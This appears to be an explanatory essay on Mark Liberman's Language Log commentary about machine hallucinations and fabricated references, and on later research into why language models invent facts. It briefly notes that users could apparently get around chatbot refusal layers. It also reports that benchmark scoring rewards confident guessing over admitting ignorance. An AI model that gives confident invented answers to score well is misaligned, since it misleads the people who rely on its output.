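# Mark Liberman on LLM hallucinations and fabricated references

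## Mark Liberman, Language Log and machine errors before chatbots

Mark Liberman is an American computational linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, where he directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects the recordings and texts that researchers use to build and test language software. He also writes for Language Log, a blog about language, where he has commented since at least 2009 on software that produces false statements in well-formed language. His early examples come from an academic search engine and a translation service. The subject became a public worry only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

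Language Log dates from 2003 and has many authors, most of them academic linguists. Each post carries its author's byline. *Archive for April, 2017* (Mair and Liberman, 2017) includes Liberman's posts on machine translation, Victor Mair's on Chinese food writing and Mark Seidenberg's on teaching reading to children who speak African American English. Mair, a scholar of Chinese at Liberman's university, has written many of the blog's posts on AI, so an opinion that appeared on Language Log is not necessarily Liberman's. Liberman also answers readers in the comments, often placing his reply in brackets inside the reader's own comment and signing it "(myl)". Some of his most useful remarks on machine error are in these replies.

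A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use LLMs to generate their answers. A hallucination is fluent machine output that presents something false or unsupported as fact. A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist.

People often confuse that last fault with two others, inventing a quotation and misreporting a real work. Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023) has an example of each, both involving Mark Twain. It answers a reader who had heard of a chatbot reciting lines of Twain's that he never wrote, and it repeats a *New York Times* example in which a chatbot might report that the frog in Twain's jumping-frog story could talk. These faults require different checks. A catalogue search will usually expose an invented book in a minute or two, but a real book cited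 for something it does not contain will pass that search, so somebody has to open it.

### Embuggerance and Feisty

In October 2009 Stephen Chrisomalis was teaching an introductory course in linguistic anthropology, and one of his students was writing a paper on laughter and humor. While searching on the topic, Chrisomalis found an entry in Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic writing, that credited "The linguistics of laughter", in the journal *English Today*, to "Embuggerance, E., and H. Feisty". Embuggerance is military slang for a nuisance. The article was real, a short review on page 47, but the two listed authors did not exist. bearingblog's *Profs. Embuggerance and Feisty* (2009) quotes his account.

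Language Log's *Embuggerance & Feisty* (2009) passed the story on in a couple of sentences. Liberman's only certain contribution is in the comments. When a reader, Sandra Wilde, missed the joke and asked how Google could have produced such a thing, he summarized the explanation that Chrisomalis had worked out.

The page with the short review also carried part of another review, including a list of words it had discussed. One line of the list was "embuggerance, elevate, feisty, holistic,". Google's software for finding authors apparently looked for strings in the order surname, given name, surname, given name. Liberman illustrated this with a colleague's name and his own. From "Yuan, Jiahong, Liberman, Mark," the software would correctly extract Jiahong Yuan and Mark Liberman. Read the same way, the line from the word list gives Elevate Embuggerance and Holistic Feisty. With the given names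 cut to initials, as in citations, E. Embuggerance and H. Feisty were mistakenly credited with a publication in *English Today*.

After the first match, the software followed its procedure correctly. The rule responded to commas and word order, and no later step checked whether anybody is called Feisty or whether the line was anywhere near a title. Liberman thought the rule unwise in this case and called the mistake a common type for software that extracts information by statistically trained pattern matching. A reader who followed the citation to page 47 would have found the article, so the reference was not strictly fabricated. But the entry looked just like a correct one. Google Scholar supplied it in BibTeX, a format that bibliography software reads, with Cambridge University Press as the publisher, and Liberman posted the record "for the benefit of future scholars".

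He then proposed, half joking, to adopt "embuggerance" as the technical term for cases where automatic tagging goes astray, and he gave it a formula. Call a reported item a true positive (TP) if it is correct and a false positive (FP) if it is not. Then

embuggerance rate = FP / (TP + FP) = 1 − precision

where precision is the share of reported items that are correct. (Liberman called this the false positive rate. Statisticians more often keep that name for the share of all the true negatives that a test wrongly flags, and call his quantity the false discovery rate.) When a reader objected that embuggerance already had a meaning, he replied that precision, recall, sensitivity and specificity had all been ordinary words too.

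Suppose a program searches the back issues of a journal that has had 1,200 authors and reports 1,000 names, of which 950 are right and 50 are scraps of word lists and advertisements. The embuggerance rate is 50/1,000, or 5%, and precision is 95%. Recall, or coverage, is 950/1,200, or about 79%. If the program instead accepts a name only directly under a title, it might report 600 names, of which 594 are right. The embuggerance rate would drop to 1%, but recall would drop to just under 50%.

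Liberman had this trade-off in mind when he added that every automatic method with decent coverage has at least a moderate embuggerance rate. He said human indexing generally has poor coverage and errors of its own. This was a practitioner's rule of thumb, offered without measurements, and the formula allows, in principle, for a program with good coverage and a low embuggerance rate. Liberman did not use the rule to excuse Google, whose algorithm he thought needed some improvement.

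Readers of Chrisomalis's own blog were meanwhile arguing the matter seriously, and Cetis' *automatic metadata generation* preserves parts of the exchange. One commenter was appalled that any academic would consider Google Scholar when university libraries offer databases indexed by professionals. Another, Dale, answered that one such database, the MLA Bibliography, was years behind with scores of journals and very weak in many languages other than English. The first was complaining about precision and the second about recall. Dale also remarked that it isn't nearly as much fun to pick on the paid databases. That may be because readers can see a false author and laugh at it, while an article missing from an index gives them nothing to notice.

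### What Google Translate made of nonsense

By the spring of 2017 Google had moved its translation service to neural machine translation, in which a neural network encodes the source text and generates the translation word by word. Translations of ordinary text clearly improved. Bill Benzon, summarizing Liberman's posts in *Google Translate and the Wondrous Limits of Deep Learning (AI)* (New Savanna, 2017), called the results noticeably better than the old system's. Problems appeared when people typed in things that were not text.

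Liberman's series on this began on April 15 with Language Log's *What a tangled web they weave*, which featured a short video of the trick and added his own trials. The recipe was to take two or three characters of kana, the Japanese syllabic scripts, that mean nothing together, and repeat them. These are some of the English "translations" he got from ャス:

| Times repeated | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | Us |
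| 3 | Chasuasu |
| 5 | Jurasurus |
| 10 | The sky chase supernatural |
| 12 | Soundtracks of the sun |
| 14 | It's a sort of a sweet sun. |
| 17 | It is a photograph of the photograph taken by a photograph |
| 21 | It is a photograph taken on the next page |
| 22 | This is a series of photographs of a series of photographs |

For the first nine repetitions, most of the output spells out the sounds in garbled form, which is roughly what a puzzled human translator might offer. At the tenth, the output becomes mostly English words, and by the seventeenth there is a grammatical sentence about photography, even though the input is still just one meaningless pair of characters repeated.

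The output did not change smoothly with the number of repetitions. Geoffrey Pullum, who also wrote for the blog, pointed out that 18 repetitions of a certain two-character Thai sequence gave "This is how it is supposed to be", as did every number up to 24, but 25 gave something else. The effect did not depend on Asian scripts. On April 27 Liberman posted results for accented Latin letters that he had told the system were Greek. Ten copies of "è" became "Things to Do", eleven became "Date of Issue No.", and twelve became "May 2009". The effect did seem to depend on translating into English. A reader who tried Polish got ungrammatical nonsense full of proper names, and Liberman replied, under Language Log's *The sphere of the sphere is the sphere of the sphere* (2017), that the system probably had many times more training material for English.

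Much of this was play. Liberman has a taste for experimental poetry, and Jacket2's *Google's neural machine translation establishes 'spiritual connection' with Stein* appreciatively discusses his comparison of the output with Gertrude Stein's repetitions. But one reader's example looks different now that chatbots invent references. Johan P, commenting on Language Log's *More Deep Translation arcana* (2017), had entered a long run of "îñ" as French and received a sentence about the "Committee on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Terrorism", with the abbreviation CEDAW and what looks like a document number. CEDAW is the real abbreviation for the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, which does have a committee. The committee named in the output sounds plausible but does not exist.

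In the 2009 Embuggerance and Feisty error, every wrong word was on the journal page, and Chrisomalis could identify the line that caused it. But no line in the input explains the committee on terrorism. Its wording must have come from what the network absorbed in training, and Liberman explained how that could happen in *Electric sheep*, posted on Language Log on April 18. An author-finder can also report no authors when it is given a list of words. A translator that must always return a translation has no such option, and any fluent sentence it produces from gibberish is an error because gibberish has no correct translation.

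Ordinary text also produced errors. The same month, a reader of the blog used Google Translate to turn a list of 30 countries into Spanish. According to Business Insider's *4 times Google Translate totally dropped the ball*, ten of the countries disappeared, Honduras appeared four times, and Guatemala and the United States appeared twice each. A year later, another reader reported that a Hungarian sentence calling vizslas, a breed of dog, the aristocrats of the dog world had been translated with aquariums in place of the dogs. These errors are less spectacular than the poems but more worrying, because someone might really want to translate such sentences, and a person who knows no Hungarian has only the English to go by.

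### "Hallucination" and common sense

In that first post of April 2017 Liberman called the outputs "recursively induced hallucinations", and he used the word repeatedly in later posts, but he did not coin it. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"* traces the term to models of neurons in the 1970s and then, by the mid-1980s, to research on image recognition and generation, where computer scientists saw hallucinations more as an opportunity than a hindrance. LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* reports that it was applied to failures of statistical translation in the 2000s. In a 2015 blog post, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used it for a citation link that his text-generating network had made up, an error much like the references chatbots later invented. Liberman drew on that post in "Electric sheep" and may well have picked up the word there.

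In 2017 Liberman used "hallucination" in the sense that Google's researchers were adopting that year, to mean a translation unrelated to its source. That is narrower than the present meaning. "Soundtracks of the sun" is a wrong translation of ャス, and anyone who has the source and can read it can see that. When a chatbot makes a claim about Twain, there may be no source text on the screen, and the reader has to check the claim against the facts.

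Liberman broadened the point in *AI hallucinations*, a Language Log post from March 2018. *Wired* had just run an article by Tom Simonite on adversarial attacks, in which an image or a recording is adjusted step by step until a neural network misreads it. Liberman observed that Google's translator could be fooled without such careful adjustments, by entering random vowels, the Vietnamese alphabet, or random banging on a Thai keyboard. He thought the quirk fairly harmless and very easy to guard against "if anyone cared enough to bother", but he was concerned that it pointed to a weakness in the underlying methods, which "lack common sense". They often returned sensible or half-sensible answers to input far outside their training data, when they should have treated it as nonsense. He wrote that more serious things could go wrong if such algorithms came to manage large areas of people's lives.

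The best objection came from a commenter named Alice, who worked on Siri, Apple's voice assistant. She wrote that Siri picks up background noise and tries to interpret it, and that nobody can train it to recognize every piece of garbage. She would rather have an assistant that sometimes responds strangely than one that ignores a real command it has only partly understood. This is the same trade-off as in 2009, where higher recall meant more false positives. Liberman answered that nobody has trained human beings on every piece of garbage either, and that we still expect them to say "Huh?" or "I'm sorry, that doesn't make any sense".

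His answer adds an option that Alice had left out, because an assistant can ask the user to repeat the command instead of ignoring it or making something up. This does not fully answer her argument, since asking again inconveniences a user who mumbled a real command. How much it does so depends on how well the software can tell a mumble from a noise, and neither of them had figures for that. Liberman's case is stronger for translation, because repeated characters are easy to spot. He had said so the previous October, in a comment on Language Log's *You need to know something* (2017). Mair had remarked there that an intelligent person given gibberish to translate would most likely refuse, or if forced would just transcribe it. Liberman replied that it would be very easy to program a translation system to do either.

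Google seems to have left that undone for some time. By June 2018, YouTube videos of the trick were drawing large audiences (one had more than 1.2 million views), and viewers who tried the examples often found that they no longer worked. Language Log's *More Google Translate hallucinations on YouTube* (2018) attributed this to continued training, which had produced different patterns of hallucination, and saw no sign of any sensible attempt to detect nonsense. That was a guess from outside the company, but later trials support it. In November 2018, Language Log's *Today's Google Translate poetry* (2018) tried five random Japanese characters. Google Translate gave "Oh yeah" when they were entered once and "We will send out a certain number of employees" when they were repeated five times.

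Google Translate kept turning random vowels into English for even longer. Language Log's *The standard deduckling* tried them again about two years after the blog's first attempt in February 2018, this time using a two-line program to generate new strings. Google Translate still identified the vowels as Hawaiian, and its English output included a sentence that began "This is the main feature in the library of important data". The subject matter had shifted toward computing and data science, with occasional mentions of storage shelves.

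## Why fluent text can be false: Liberman's explanation and its rivals

Geoffrey Pullum noticed that Google Translate's output changed abruptly as he repeated two Thai characters, and he thought Language Log's readers deserved an explanation. In April 2017 he wrote to Liberman that ordinary people imagine the program does roughly what a human translator does, so they expect a translator's mistakes, such as a wrong sense from the dictionary or a missed idiom. Pullum thought something "wildly, disastrously different" was going on. Liberman replied on the blog with *Electric sheep*, which he called a sketch because he had no time for more.

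He started from Google's description of its system as a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, with eight layers to encode the source text and eight to produce the translation. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds the result of each step into the next. Liberman then turned to Karpathy's blog post. Karpathy had found that a network of this type, once trained on a body of text, can produce new text in the same style indefinitely. One trained on Shakespeare produced speeches for Pandarus and Duke Vincentio that look right but mean almost nothing. Another, trained on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia, produced an encyclopedia entry that mentions a "Civil Liberalization and Infantry Resolution 265 National Party in Hungary", inside the double brackets that mark a link to another article.

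Unlike Karpathy's networks, Google's system translated text, worked with fragments of words rather than letters, and had trained on trillions of words. But it too was recurrent, and Liberman concluded that it could therefore turn meaningless input into elaborate hallucinations that "nevertheless evoke aspects of its experience". On this account, the part of the system that wrote English had learned what English looks like and kept producing it even when the source text had no meaning to translate. The imaginary committee on terrorism presumably came from real United Nations documents in the same way.

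Pullum offered an analogy for the sudden jumps. In 1921 the logician Emil Post had studied a very simple rule for rewriting strings of symbols, and Pullum had just written a seven-line script that repeatedly applied a version of this rule to its own output. The script stopped after 410 steps when given 14 copies of the letter b, after 409 when given 15, and after 408 when given 16, but with 17 it went into complicated loops. A process that works on its own output can therefore be erratic, but Karpathy's part of the explanation is still needed to account for the fluency, since Post's rule has no training data and doesn't produce sentences about photography.

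In the comments, a reader called dfan suggested that the translator simply gives the most probable translation, and would report very low confidence in it if it could. Liberman answered that "probability" didn't really apply. Older systems had explicitly estimated probabilities, and the estimates were badly wrong, although a right answer usually scored above most wrong ones. He wrote that the new networks no longer calculated probabilities and just mapped inputs to outputs. That was an overstatement, since Google's network did compute a probability for each possible next fragment. More importantly, though, such a number is a poor guide to whether a translation is correct when the input is unlike anything in the training data. Another reader asked whether the network had been trained on too little text. Liberman said no, because the hallucinations get more vivid with more training material.

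### Words that are likely to come next

In December 2022, a reader named Philip Taylor commented on the Language Log post *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* that he would have expected an LLM to have an internal model of the meaning of the sentence it was about to produce. "You would have been wrong," Liberman replied. These systems are very large networks of matrix products with simple nonlinear functions in between. They involve no explicit "semantic" model, he wrote, only patterns of which words, letters or sounds occur together.

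Bill Benzon offered a supporting thought experiment in which each word in the training texts is replaced with a bead whose color stands for that word. A network trained on the strings of beads would learn to continue them just as an LLM continues text, but nobody could read the result until someone turned the beads back into words. In the post's own example of an error, ChatGPT recommended dark blue when asked what color to paint the Royal Marines in a Napoleonic battle scene. The marines of that period wore red, but their modern dress uniform is dark blue, so recent writing about them would tend to favor the wrong answer.

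Liberman put the idea most briefly two months later, in Language Log's *Bing gets weird* (2023). Microsoft had built a version of ChatGPT into its search engine, and users were posting conversations in which it seemed to have emotional breakdowns. Liberman wondered what training data lay behind them, because chatbots of this kind, he wrote, "just spin out word sequences that their training estimates to be probable". In symbols, a language model gives a text of *m* words the probability

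P(w₁ w₂ … wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁)

where P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability that the second word is w₂, given that the first was w₁. (In practice the units are often pieces of words.) To write, the model picks a first word, then a second that suits the first, and so on. No factor in the product stands for whether the finished text is true.

An invented example, not Liberman's, illustrates how often this could produce false references. Suppose a model has learned the names of 20 authors who write about laughter, 20 titles that several of them might have used, 10 journals and 10 years. These combine into 20 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 40,000 well-formed references, of which perhaps 50 exist. If the model has learned only what belongs in each slot, and fills each slot at random, about 99.9% of the references it writes will be false.

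Real models do much better than that, because each choice depends on the earlier ones. Suppose that once a model has written an author's name, it has a 90% chance of picking a title this author really used, then a 90% chance of the right journal and a 90% chance of the right year. It will get all three right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). More than a quarter of the references will still contain a mistake, and one in ten will credit an author with a title the author never used. A reader could not spot the faulty references by eye, since every part is plausible.

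A commenter called Haamu found Liberman's sentence dismissive and proposed describing the sequences as "probable and preferable". To Haamu, the chatbots seemed to follow rules that the developers had laid over the basic text generation, for instance when they declined to express political opinions. Haamu also found that they kept track of context remarkably well. During more than two hours of planning a book with Haamu, ChatGPT had consistently worked out what phrases like "the four points" referred to.

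In an update to the post, Liberman said that Haamu had made some good points. He agreed that there seemed to be an additional "just say no" layer, which users could apparently get around. He doubted that handling context required a separate system, and thought a bigger or more elaborate network was more likely. Another commenter, Eric Ringger, confirmed this, explaining that the transformer, the design behind these models, captures both short- and long-range connections between words. Liberman also complained that OpenAI and Microsoft were not disclosing enough detail for outsiders to be sure.

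The word "preferable" referred to more than rules about politics. Liberman's post quoted OpenAI's description of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank alternative answers and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher. The formula above still holds after this training, but its probabilities no longer estimate how often a text would appear in the original data. Whether the training makes the output truer depends on which errors the rankers can recognize. They may well mark down a familiar conspiracy theory, but a tidy reference to a nonexistent paper could easily get past them unless they look it up.

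### Zellig Harris and grammar from text

Two other readers of the Bing post, Rick Rubenstein and Phil H, were struck by how good the grammar had become. Liberman's impression was that the new models had basically confirmed the American linguist Zellig Harris's claim in the 1950s that syntax, semantics and pragmatics would emerge from the right mathematical analysis of very large amounts of text. Harris had underestimated how much text it would take and had expected quite different mathematics. Liberman acknowledged that children learn language from many orders of magnitude less. Even so, he saw ChatGPT as "just another example of how quantity can turn into quality", not as a change of approach.

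In *Latent trees*, a Language Log post from September 2025, Liberman used numbers from a post he had written in 2003 to show that counting pairs of words is enough to recover some of a phrase's structure. In a collection of about a billion words of medical writing, "sickle cell" occurs 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, so the first two words of "sickle cell anemia" belong together. "Rat bile" occurs 203 times and "bile duct" 22,366 times, so the last two words of "rat bile duct" belong together. The post discusses, among other work, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025), which argues that language models do learn nontrivial aspects of linguistic structure and that linguists ignore them at their peril.

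A commenter called DJL, a linguist, had objected to the comparison under the Bing post, arguing that predicting the next word is not mastery of grammar, because a child acquires a mapping between sound and meaning. The comparison also raises a problem for Liberman's reply to Taylor. If semantics emerges from the analysis of text, then a network that has analyzed enough text should contain some. Liberman seems to have come to agree. When a reader of "Latent trees" doubted that statistics could deal with matters such as what a pronoun refers to, he answered that aspects of the concepts involved should be "implicit" in the network. In 2022 he had denied only the presence of an explicit semantic model, one that somebody had designed and built in.

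Harris's idea also suggests why language models became fluent before they became accurate. Nearly every sentence in a large collection of English text is evidence about English grammar, but there may be only one sentence, or none, about the year an obscure article appeared.

### Rare facts and tests that reward guessing

The scarcity of evidence about particular facts is central to the explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. The team asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. One chatbot placed the work at Harvard in 2005 and another at MIT in 2007, but Kalai had finished it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

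Their theory begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text is entirely valid. Then they imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The language model can serve as the judge in this test: it accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model writes errors is then tied to the rate at which it misjudges items:

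error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that scores above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The first model in the example of the 40,000 references fills its slots at random, so every reference scores 1/40,000. There are 39,950 possible errors, which puts the threshold at 1/39,950, just above that score. The judge therefore rejects everything and is wrong about the valid half of the test, so the misjudgment rate is 1/2. Nothing in the output or the real text scores above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 50/39,950, or about 99.87%, and the true rate is 99.875%.

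Some of the assumptions are harmless, since the mistakes in real training text, for example, should only make matters worse. The assumption that δ is small matters more. Kalai and colleagues argue that it will be small after ordinary pretraining, because otherwise the model could fit its training text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. But a finished product need not stay calibrated. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable because models can abstain. Liberman made a similar point in 2018, when he said that we expect people to answer garbage with "Huh?".

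The theory makes a more specific prediction about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. The full theorem subtracts several corrections from this minimum, including one that shrinks from almost 12 percentage points with a million training examples to half a point with a billion.

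The rare-facts argument explains invented birthdays better than it explains invented references. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), two of the same authors, Kalai and Vempala, observe that publications are rarely mentioned only once. Even a paper that nobody cites is usually listed on the author's CV, on an institution's web page and in several indexes. They conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles" and suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles. If they are right, the rare-facts argument mostly fails to explain invented references, the most common complaint scholars make about chatbots.

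The second half of the 2025 paper may better explain fabricated references. After pretraining, developers tune models and compare them on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right, and the 30% guess has an expected score of −6. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature* in May,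 states this argument in its title.

The argument makes Haamu's "preferable" less flattering, since what developers prefer may include confident guesses. The arithmetic shows that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but it doesn't show how many of the false statements in everyday use come from tuning models to do well on those tests.

This account shares Liberman's basic point that a model fitted to true text will still produce fluent falsehoods. Its mathematics assumes no more semantics than his explanation did. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a fact in Kalai and Vempala's framework is whatever belongs to the distribution of documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia.

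Liberman's 2017 explanation relied on recurrence, whereas Kalai and colleagues' result applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, whatever its design. They consider producing one word at a time no more significant in a machine than in a human speaker. Transformers also hallucinate, although they lack the recurrent layers of an LSTM. Recurrence is therefore best treated as an explanation of the wild swings in Google Translate, not of false references in general.

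### A familiar name

Neither account describes what happens inside a particular network when it gets a reference wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to find out by studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models. They built a more readable approximation of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others. They then changed these features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as predicted.

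The researchers tested the model with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When they had it merely continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "pickleball". When they asked the chatbot instead, its reply was an apology saying it could find no record of him. The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the chatbot something. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the default ones. When the researchers switched on the "known" features during the Batkin question, the model named a random sport, in some cases chess.

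The same mechanism seems to have produced a false reference. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, whose networks Liberman had written about in 2017, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's own authors and a less familiar name, the model declined to answer. Some of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined in his case too. It had apparently treated recognizing the name as having an answer, and then made a reasonable guess by naming a well-known paper from the right field.

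Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence has limits. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of their prompts. The changes they had to make were large compared with the features' normal activity, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The Karpathy case is also a single error in a single model. That error is a wrong attribution, and models might invent titles through a different process.

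Still, the result fits Liberman's picture quite well in one respect, because a network could learn which names are familiar from how often they occur and which words appear near them. The result also adds something missing from his account, in which a model can't answer "Huh?" unless somebody adds a layer for it. In Haiku, training had produced a refusal mechanism inside the network, which failed when the name was familiar.

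### Is there a semantic model?

Other experiments in the same study cast doubt on the claim that there is no semantic model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers Austin. The researchers found features for Texas active at an intermediate step, although the prompt does not mention Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, they also found features for a possible rhyme word, such as "rabbit", active before the model began the line that would end with it. This evidence suggests that Taylor was at least partly right to expect a model of the sentence about to be produced.

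Liberman's statement is still correct if "explicit" is read strictly, because nobody programmed a Texas feature. His 2025 remark about implicit concepts even suggests that something like it would develop. Benzon's bead analogy also holds, since a network trained on colored beads could develop a feature that played the same role as the Texas feature without anyone being able to tell what the beads meant. But the Texas feature undermines an inference many readers would draw from the 2022 exchange, that the network has nothing between its input and output except a record of which words occur together.

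For references, the question is whether the network represents who wrote what, or only which names and titles belong together. Researchers could test this with names and titles that often occur together for some other reason. Noam Chomsky's name often appears beside *Verbal Behavior* because he wrote a famous hostile review of it, but B. F. Skinner wrote the book. A correct answer alone would be weak evidence, since a model could have memorized the phrase "Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*". Researchers would need to find features that distinguish authors from critics across many such pairs, including ones phrased in unfamiliar ways, and then alter those features as they altered Texas. If the model's other answers about the book changed to match, giving the critic's dates and university as the author's, that would be good evidence of a semantic model in Taylor's sense. If the only features they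 could find tracked familiarity, Liberman's description would be close to complete for this kind of error.

Some evidence already suggests that networks encode more than how familiar a piece of text is. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were accurate. To test their own explanation, developers could train two copies of a model on the same text and tune only one with penalties for wrong answers. If that copy invented far fewer references while still getting about as many right, grading without such penalties would be largely to blame.

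## Invented facts, quotations and references, and what scholars can trust

Liberman does not appear to have written a Language Log post about a chatbot that invented a reference. The newest page of Language Log's *Archive for Artificial intelligence*, which runs to November 2026, has posts on job-interview chatbots, Gmail searches and an automatic transcript that turned Sam Altman into "Sam Outman", but none on false bibliographies. The closest is a November 2026 post recommending snarXiv, a joke program that has been generating random titles and abstracts for imaginary physics papers for 16 years. Liberman's views on trusting chatbots are scattered through posts and comments about other kinds of error.

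### Marines, ducks and maps

In "Alexa down, ChatGPT up?", published in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, Liberman asked why companies were cutting back on voice assistants just as people were admiring chatbots. He found what he called a "sensible (and plausible)" explanation in an essay that Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI, had written shortly before the release.

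Marcus had five guesses about why LLMs were not yet running Alexa. They were inherently unreliable, and people would abandon an assistant that made frequent errors. Nobody knew how to stop LLMs from insulting users, giving bad advice or making things up. His example was Galactica, which Meta had trained on scientific writing and took offline within days. Amazon didn't want to get sued. An assistant that conversed freely would also raise expectations it couldn't meet. Finally, an LLM produces words, and somebody would have to build another system to turn them into actions.

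Some of Language Log's readers disagreed. One, astrange, thought the main obstacle was the cost of running the models. Another, GH, pointed out that ChatGPT could already write computer code, which a device might run instead of displaying. GH was right about that, and developers now routinely let models operate other software. Marcus's first two reasons have held up better, but the first depends on users noticing the errors. People know immediately when Alexa plays the wrong song, but a scholar who asks for a reference may not find out for years that it is false.

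The wrong answer about the Royal Marines' uniforms came from a Mashable article, whose headline advised readers who needed facts to stay away from ChatGPT. Liberman's version is a little longer than Mashable's, so he may have asked ChatGPT the question again. It includes a warning that the exact shade of blue might vary and a suggestion to do research. The warning was misplaced, because it was doubtful that the coats were blue at all.

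Liberman also retried some questions he had earlier put to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and found that ChatGPT did "much better" in the cases he checked. It correctly answered that ducks lay eggs and lions don't, and that only certain ticks carry Lyme disease. This was real progress, but these facts appear in a great many texts, so it is little evidence of how the same model would do with the page numbers of an obscure article.

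In February 2023 Liberman spoke on a panel about LLMs and the teaching of writing. His slides, Language Log's *LLM Background* (2023), include a sample from a simple statistical model of about 1991, trained on the Alice books, Genesis and Revelation: "Alice was beginning to write out a history of all flesh". He said the newer models' output was more like Wikipedia than surrealist poetry, but concluded that they still imitated patterns in their training material and didn't "understand" things, form theories or apply logic. He expected that greater size alone wouldn't change this, though he wondered about "the next generation". The remark about logic looks dated after OpenAI's 2026 announcement, covered on Language Log, that it had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, but skill at proofs doesn't give a model knowledge of who published what.

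Two posts on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, are probably also Liberman's, though only his replies in the comments of the second identify him. Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?*, from August 2025, discusses a report in The Register that GPT-5 had drawn a map of the United States with states called "Onegon" and "Gelahbrin". The blogger entered the same prompt and got a better map, though it still labeled North Dakota "MOROTA". When he asked for a written list of the states with their capitals and areas, every entry was correct. He then asked for a drawn timeline of the presidents, and the next-to-last one was "EDWARD WIERDL". GPT-5 responded that the timeline contained fictional names and offered to do better, but he ran out of time after eight attempts.

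So a correct answer from GPT-5 in one format didn't mean it would answer correctly in another, and it couldn't fix its mistake even after recognizing it. The commenter Gregory Kusnick thought the model was treating the lettering on the map as part of the picture, not as language. If so, the misspelled state names have a different cause from invented references, even if both look like ignorance.

Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) makes that separation. It describes hallucinations as "plausible but false facts or references" and adds that they "remain a problem, but every answer is not a hallucination". This is the closest Liberman comes to a statement on invented references, and it is an aside in a post about a drawing of a possum with the label "nose" attached to its leg. The post also asks why GPT-5 doesn't politely refuse to label pictures, much as Liberman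 had asked in 2018 why Google Translate didn't refuse gibberish. He had expected GPT-5 to do badly at labelling a picture that somebody else supplied, but he tried one and reported that he'd been wrong.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, quotes a stronger complaint that "hallucination" has become nearly worthless because people use it for any mistake a model makes. This loose usage obscures which check a scholar needs to make. A catalogue search won't help with a false explanation, which may require a dictionary or an expert.

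Language Log's best-known example of a false explanation comes from an April 2023 guest post by Conal Boyce, *An example of ChatGPT "hallucinating"?*. Boyce asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) what the Spanish phrase *una trampa de gato por liebre*, literally "a trap of cat for hare", means. It correctly defined the phrase as a bait-and-switch trick, but said it came from somebody using a trap intended for cats to catch hares. Boyce pointed out that the phrase much more likely came from a swindler passing off cat meat as hare at the market. He suspected that the chatbot had joined *trampa* to *gato* and read the pair as "cat trap".

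Boyce judged the explanation by its plausibility and by comparing it with another he had seen online, which is how most people would check it. A reader who tried the phrase got a different story, about using cats to hunt hares. When the reader asked for a source, the chatbot switched to the market version. The change is good evidence that it had no source for its first answer. Agreement after a challenge is weaker evidence, because a chatbot may also agree with a user who is wrong.

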